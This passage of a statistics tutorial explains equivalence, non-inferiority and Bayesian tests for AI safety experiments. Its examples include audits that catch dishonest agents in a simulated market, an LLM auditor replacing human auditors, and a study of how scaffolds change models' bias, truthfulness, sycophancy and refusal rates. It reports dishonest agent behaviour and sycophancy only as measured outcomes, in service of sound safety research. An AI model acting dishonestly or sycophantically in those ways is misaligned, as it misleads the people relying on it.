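An estimate of −1.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 0.3, would fail because the data would be compatible both with audits having no effect and with audits being worth their cost.

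With 128 runs, any estimate within 1.24 points of zero passes the equivalence test. If audits truly have no effect, the estimate has about a 76% chance of passing. That chance falls to 57% if audits prevent 1 harmful task per 100, and to 5% if they prevent 3. About 175 runs would be needed for a 90% chance of passing when audits have no effect. With fewer than about 46 runs, even an estimate of exactly zero fails, because the interval extends past the margin.

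### Combining the two tests

For each result in the invented market, the ordinary test uses the 95% interval and the equivalence test uses the 90% interval.

| Runs | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | −4.5 | −5.5 to −3.5 | −5.4 to −3.6 | Different and important |
| 512 | −3.5 | −4.5 to −2.5 | −4.4 to −2.6 | Different, importance unresolved |
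| 512 | −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | −2.4 to −0.6 | Different but negligible |
| 128 | −0.5 | −2.6 to 1.6 | −2.3 to 1.3 | Equivalent |
| 128 | −1.5 | −3.6 to 0.6 | −3.3 to 0.3 | Inconclusive |

The estimate of −1.5 appears twice with different verdicts because the standard error with 512 runs is half that with 128. A result can't be "different but negligible" with 128 runs, since a significant estimate has to be at least 2.1 points from zero and an equivalent one at most 1.24. That verdict requires more than about 210 runs.

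The p-value alone cannot distinguish these cases. Patra and Jha work out two versions of their reading-app trial that both give p = 0.034. In both, the app is worth buying only if it raises scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations. With 100 pupils per group, the gain is 0.30 and the 90% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.53, so it is unclear whether the app is worth buying. With 10,000 pupils per group, the gain is 0.03 and the interval runs from 0.007 to 0.053, so the app works but its effect is too small to justify buying it.

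An equivalence test can show no meaningful effect either because a mechanism doesn't work or because it was never connected, so a claim of equivalence needs a positive control. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal activations of eight language models and asked each whether anything had changed. It measured success as the chance that an altered run scores higher than an unaltered one, where 50% is guessing. The result was 50.07%, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. As a positive control, a model trained to report such changes classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly, which showed that the measurement could detect success.

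If the answers had varied freely, 11,216 pairs would have given a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is too large for a bound this narrow, so most answers probably did not vary at all. The model Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every usable trial, which fixes its score at 50%, but its confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs 64.7% of the time. Ferrara therefore limits the null result to the yes-or-no answers.

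### Showing that a change does not make safety worse

Operators who replace a safeguard with a cheaper one need to rule out a loss of safety but not a gain, so they run only one of the two one-sided tests, called a non-inferiority test.

Suppose human auditors in the invented market prevent 8 harmful tasks per 100, and the operators want to use an LLM auditor instead. They decide beforehand to accept an increase of fewer than 3 harmful tasks per 100. In 128 runs, half with each kind of auditor, there are 0.8 more harmful tasks per 100 with the LLM auditor. The upper end of the 90% interval is 2.6, which is below 3, so the LLM auditor passes. Drug trials usually apply a stricter threshold of 2.5% to this one-sided test, which corresponds to the upper end of a 95% interval. The LLM auditor would also pass at that threshold, because the upper end is 2.9.

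If the two kinds of auditor are equally good, the non-inferiority test passes 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the equivalence test. An estimate of −1.5 points fails the equivalence test but easily passes the non-inferiority test.

The noninferiority margin has to be smaller than the old safeguard's benefit. If human auditors prevented only 3 harmful tasks per 100, an LLM auditor that did nothing would be only 3 points worse. If human auditors prevented 8 per 100, an LLM auditor within a margin of 3 points would still prevent at least 5. A third arm without auditors can check whether human auditors really prevent 8 per 100 in this simulation.

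Small losses can also add up over a series of replacements. A change that raises harm by 1 point passes about 59% of the time. Five such changes in a row would add 5 points, even though each passed when compared with the version before it. The operators should therefore compare each new version with the original.

### Bayesian answers

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the effect size before considering the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior. The experimenter can then state the probability that the effect lies inside the margin, which is closer to what most operators want to know than a p-value is.

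A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Usually, one is that the effect is exactly zero and the other is that it is drawn from a prior distribution. A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of zero effect means the data are five times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

The table applies both methods to an estimate of −0.5 points in the invented market, using a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 point represents a belief that audits do little, and one with 10 points represents almost no opinion.

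| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor for zero, 128 runs | Probability inside ±3 before the data | After 10 runs | After 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3 | 99.7% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 points | 2.7 | 68% | 80% | 99.4% |
| 10 points | 8.5 | 24% | 60% | 99.1% |

The three priors lead to almost the same probability after 128 runs, but not after ten. The sceptic's 99.8% after ten runs comes almost entirely from the prior, which already gave 99.7%. A report should therefore give the probability both before and after the data.

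The Bayes factor depends on the prior even with 128 runs. A wide prior puts weight on effects of 10 or 20 points, which the data contradict, so an effect of zero fits better by comparison. An experimenter who wants evidence for "no effect" can therefore strengthen it by choosing a wider prior. Patra and Jha warn that a Bayes factor favouring an effect of exactly zero does not show that the effect is negligible. In their trial with 10,000 pupils per group, the same data give a significant p-value of 0.034 and a Bayes factor of 3.7 to 1 in favour of exactly zero. That ratio falls to 1.5 to 1 under a narrower prior and rises to 7.7 to 1 under a wider one.

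The posterior probability that an effect lies inside the margin is more useful than an equivalence test for judging a claim that a mechanism makes no meaningful difference. It works best when earlier experiments justify the prior and researchers specify the prior in their plan in advance. Otherwise, an equivalence test is preferable because it needs fewer assumptions.

### A large study with a registered margin

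*Safety Under Scaffolding*, the preregistered study by Gringras, shows what equivalence tests add and what they can conceal. It asks whether the safety of a language model changes when the model works inside a scaffold, a program that organises its calls. The six models came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6), OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), Meta (Llama 4 Maverick), DeepSeek (V3.2) and Mistral (Large 2). Each answered directly and through three scaffolds:

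- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and may use simple tools;
- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer and the first may revise it once;
- map-reduce, which splits the question into parts, has separate calls answer them and combines the results.

Four benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained. The plan set a margin of 2 percentage points, which Gringras considers the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

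Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.017) but small enough to count as equivalent to zero, with 90% intervals of −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the critic. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

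The results for single benchmarks look quite different. An asterisk marks effects that are equivalent to zero within 2 points.

| Change in safe answers, in points | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Truthfulness | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8* | −0.8* | −7.3 |

Only four of the twelve separate effects are equivalent to zero. The critic's average of −0.8 points combines a loss of 7.6 points on bias with gains on truthfulness and sycophancy. ReAct's average combines three effects near zero with a loss of 5.2 points on refusals. The averages also depend on how many questions each benchmark contains. If half the questions tested refusals and the rest were split equally among the other three benchmarks, ReAct's average would be about −2.5 points and would no longer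 be equivalent to zero.

Opposite changes across models cancelled out most in the sycophancy result for map-reduce, which covers five models. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points in Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 in Llama 4, while the other three models changed by −4.2, +1.2 and +3.3. The average change was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to +2.07 points. If the margin had been just a tenth of a point wider, map-reduce would have passed the test as harmless on sycophancy, even though the share for Opus 4.6 fell by a third.

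Part of the loss under map-reduce comes from the measurement. Three of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, but the calls that answered the parts almost never received the answer options. When Gringras added the options to those calls for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four models recovered 40% to 91% of the loss and Llama 4 recovered none. The 7.3-point drop in benchmark scores therefore does not show that the scaffold weakened the models' values by that amount.

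### How firm the scaffolding results are

The harm from the map-reduce scaffold was significant in all 18 analyses on the main specification curve, and the scaffold multiplied the odds of a safe answer by 0.51 to 0.73. The harm was also significant in 233 of the 256 analyses on the broader curve that included map-reduce.

The small effects were less stable. ReAct's effect was significant in 12 of the 18 main analyses and the critic's in 15. Without Opus 4.6, neither was significant. On the broader curve of five models, Gringras reports that 74.2% of analyses found a significant improvement with the critic, the opposite of the main result. Such reversals are unsurprising when an average combines large opposite effects, because leaving out one model or benchmark can change its sign.

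The study departed from its plan in several ways, all listed in the paper. Its main analysis was a logistic regression that accounts for repeated use of the same questions, instead of the planned mixed model. Gringras added Mistral Large 2 to the five registered models before seeing results, and analysed only the short versions of the questions. The main specification curve included far fewer than the planned 1,000 to 2,000 analyses. A configuration error limited all answers to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 with scaffolds. The lower limit could make scaffolds look less safe by cutting answers off. Gemini 3 Pro gave more unreadable answers with ReAct than without it, and excluding unreadable answers changed ReAct's effect on the model from −1.6 to +0.6 points on multiple-choice questions.

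Two of the limits Gringras names bear directly on the null results. The ReAct scaffold had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, so its near-zero average effect may not carry over to agents that retrieve outside information. The four benchmarks also measure fairly mild failings and leave out dangers such as deception or help with weapons. The study covers six models from February 2026, and Gringras built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

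### Guarding against cancellation

An average effect can be small because opposite effects cancel, and those effects can vary with almost any feature of the data. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of LLM judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. On average, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by only 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the best third.

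The experimenter should therefore list in the plan the groups in which a mechanism might work differently, such as models, scenarios and settings of the other mechanisms, and report the effect in each. A claim that audits make no difference in any group needs an equivalence test in every group, and every test must pass. This takes many runs. Splitting the 128 runs of the invented market by whether suspension is on leaves 64 in each half. The standard error for each half is then 1.5 points, and each test passes only about 27% of the time even if audits do nothing. The interaction between audits and suspension has a standard error of 2.12 points, so its 90% interval extends 3.5 points either side of the estimate and cannot fit within a margin of 3 points.

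An experimenter with 128 runs can therefore show that the average effect is negligible but cannot rule out opposing effects that cancel out. An accurate report limits its claim to the average and includes the separate estimates with their wide intervals. Any large estimate among them is worth testing in a new experiment.

### Margins chosen after the data

Any data set passes an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. In the experiment with five runs per arm that found a 4-point reduction, the 90% interval ends at −11, so someone could claim that audits are "equivalent to no audits within 12 points". If the margin is picked to fit the interval, the test no longer limits false claims of equivalence to 5%.

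For each null result, Zhang and Yang report the smallest margin the result would have passed, rather than testing it against a margin fixed in advance. They call this smallest margin an exclusion bound, meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large. This is legitimate because the true effect is smaller than the bound in at least 95% of repeated studies. Readers are left to decide whether the bound is small enough for their purpose.

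Giving the old and new versions of a judge identical facts about a proposal, for example, narrowed the gap between them by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, with a bound of 0.14. This bound is informative because the gaps were about 0.3. Another result has a bound too wide to be useful. An exploratory analysis of two judge families had suggested that a short list of a proposal's real flaws narrowed the gap by 0.21 standard deviations more than a list taken from a different proposal. A planned replication with a third family gave −0.08, with a bound of 0.43. Zhang and Yang label this replication "null" in their table of results, but they rightly call it inconclusive in their appendix. Its 95% interval, −0.49 to 0.33, includes the original estimate.

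### When a small effect matters

Whether an effect is negligible depends on the decision it informs. The margin in the invented market is 3 points because audits cost $600 per 100 tasks and each harmful task costs $200. If one harmful task in a thousand caused $1 million of damage, the average cost would rise to about $1,200, and audits would pay for themselves by preventing 0.5 harmful tasks per 100. An equivalence test with a 0.5-point margin needs 36 times as many runs as one with a 3-point margin, about 4,600, for the same 76% chance of passing.

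Scale can also make a small effect important when the remedy has a fixed cost. The 0.8-point loss with ReAct would mean 8,000 more unsafe answers per million questions like those in the benchmarks. A developer who can prevent them with a week of engineering should not dismiss the loss because it falls inside a 2-point margin. If the cost grows with use, as with audits charged per task, scale doesn't affect whether the remedy is worthwhile.

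Several weak mechanisms can be worth combining if their effects add up and they cost little. Five warnings that each prevent 1 harmful task per 100 would together prevent 5. But five kinds of audit with that effect would cost $3,000 per 100 tasks and save $1,000, so combining them would not make them worthwhile. The experimenter should test the whole package in case some mechanisms prevent the same harmful tasks.

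A small effect can also be smaller than errors in the simulation that more runs do not reduce. Suppose a model labels the tasks in the invented market and misses 10% of harmful tasks without audits but 14% with them, because audits make the transcripts longer. If the true harm rate is 20% in both arms, the measured rates are 18% and 17.2%, so audits appear to prevent 0.8 harmful tasks per 100. With enough runs, this false effect becomes highly significant. In Gringras's study, two LLM judges disagreed on about 5% of the cases both labeled for refusal. Such errors cancel if they are equally common with and without a scaffold, but a modest imbalance could create an effect of 0.8 points on that benchmark.

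The experimenter can estimate these errors by manually checking a random sample of labels from each arm and varying details that should not matter, such as the order of tools. If changing such a detail shifts the effect of audits by 2 points, a 1-point effect found in one version of the simulation is evidence only about that version.

### Wording the conclusion

The sentences below, for the invented market, give the estimate, the interval and the threshold, so that readers can check the verdict.

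| Verdict | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Different and important | "In 512 runs, audits prevented 4.5 harmful tasks per 100 (90% interval 3.6 to 5.4), more than the 3 that would cover their cost." |
| Different, importance unresolved | "Audits prevented 3.5 harmful tasks per 100 (95% interval 2.5 to 4.5), but the true figure may be below the 3 that would cover their cost." |
| Different but negligible | "Audits prevented 1.5 harmful tasks per 100 (90% interval 0.6 to 2.4), too few to cover their cost." |
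| Equivalent | "On average over the other settings, audits changed harm by less than 3 tasks per 100 in either direction (estimate −0.5, 90% interval −2.3 to 1.3). Replacing half of the dishonest agents lowered harm by 10, so the simulation could register a change." |
| Not inferior | "Replacing human auditors with an LLM added fewer than 3 harmful tasks per 100 (estimate 0.8, upper limit 2.6)." |
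| Inconclusive | "These 128 runs do not show whether audits are worth their cost. They may prevent up to 3.3 harmful tasks per 100 or cause up to 0.3 (90% interval)." |
| No margin set in advance | "The data rule out changes of 11.1 harmful tasks per 100 or more, but smaller effects that would matter remain possible." |
| Opposite effects | "Audits prevented 5 harmful tasks per 100 without the suspension rule and caused 5 with it, so the average of zero describes neither market." |
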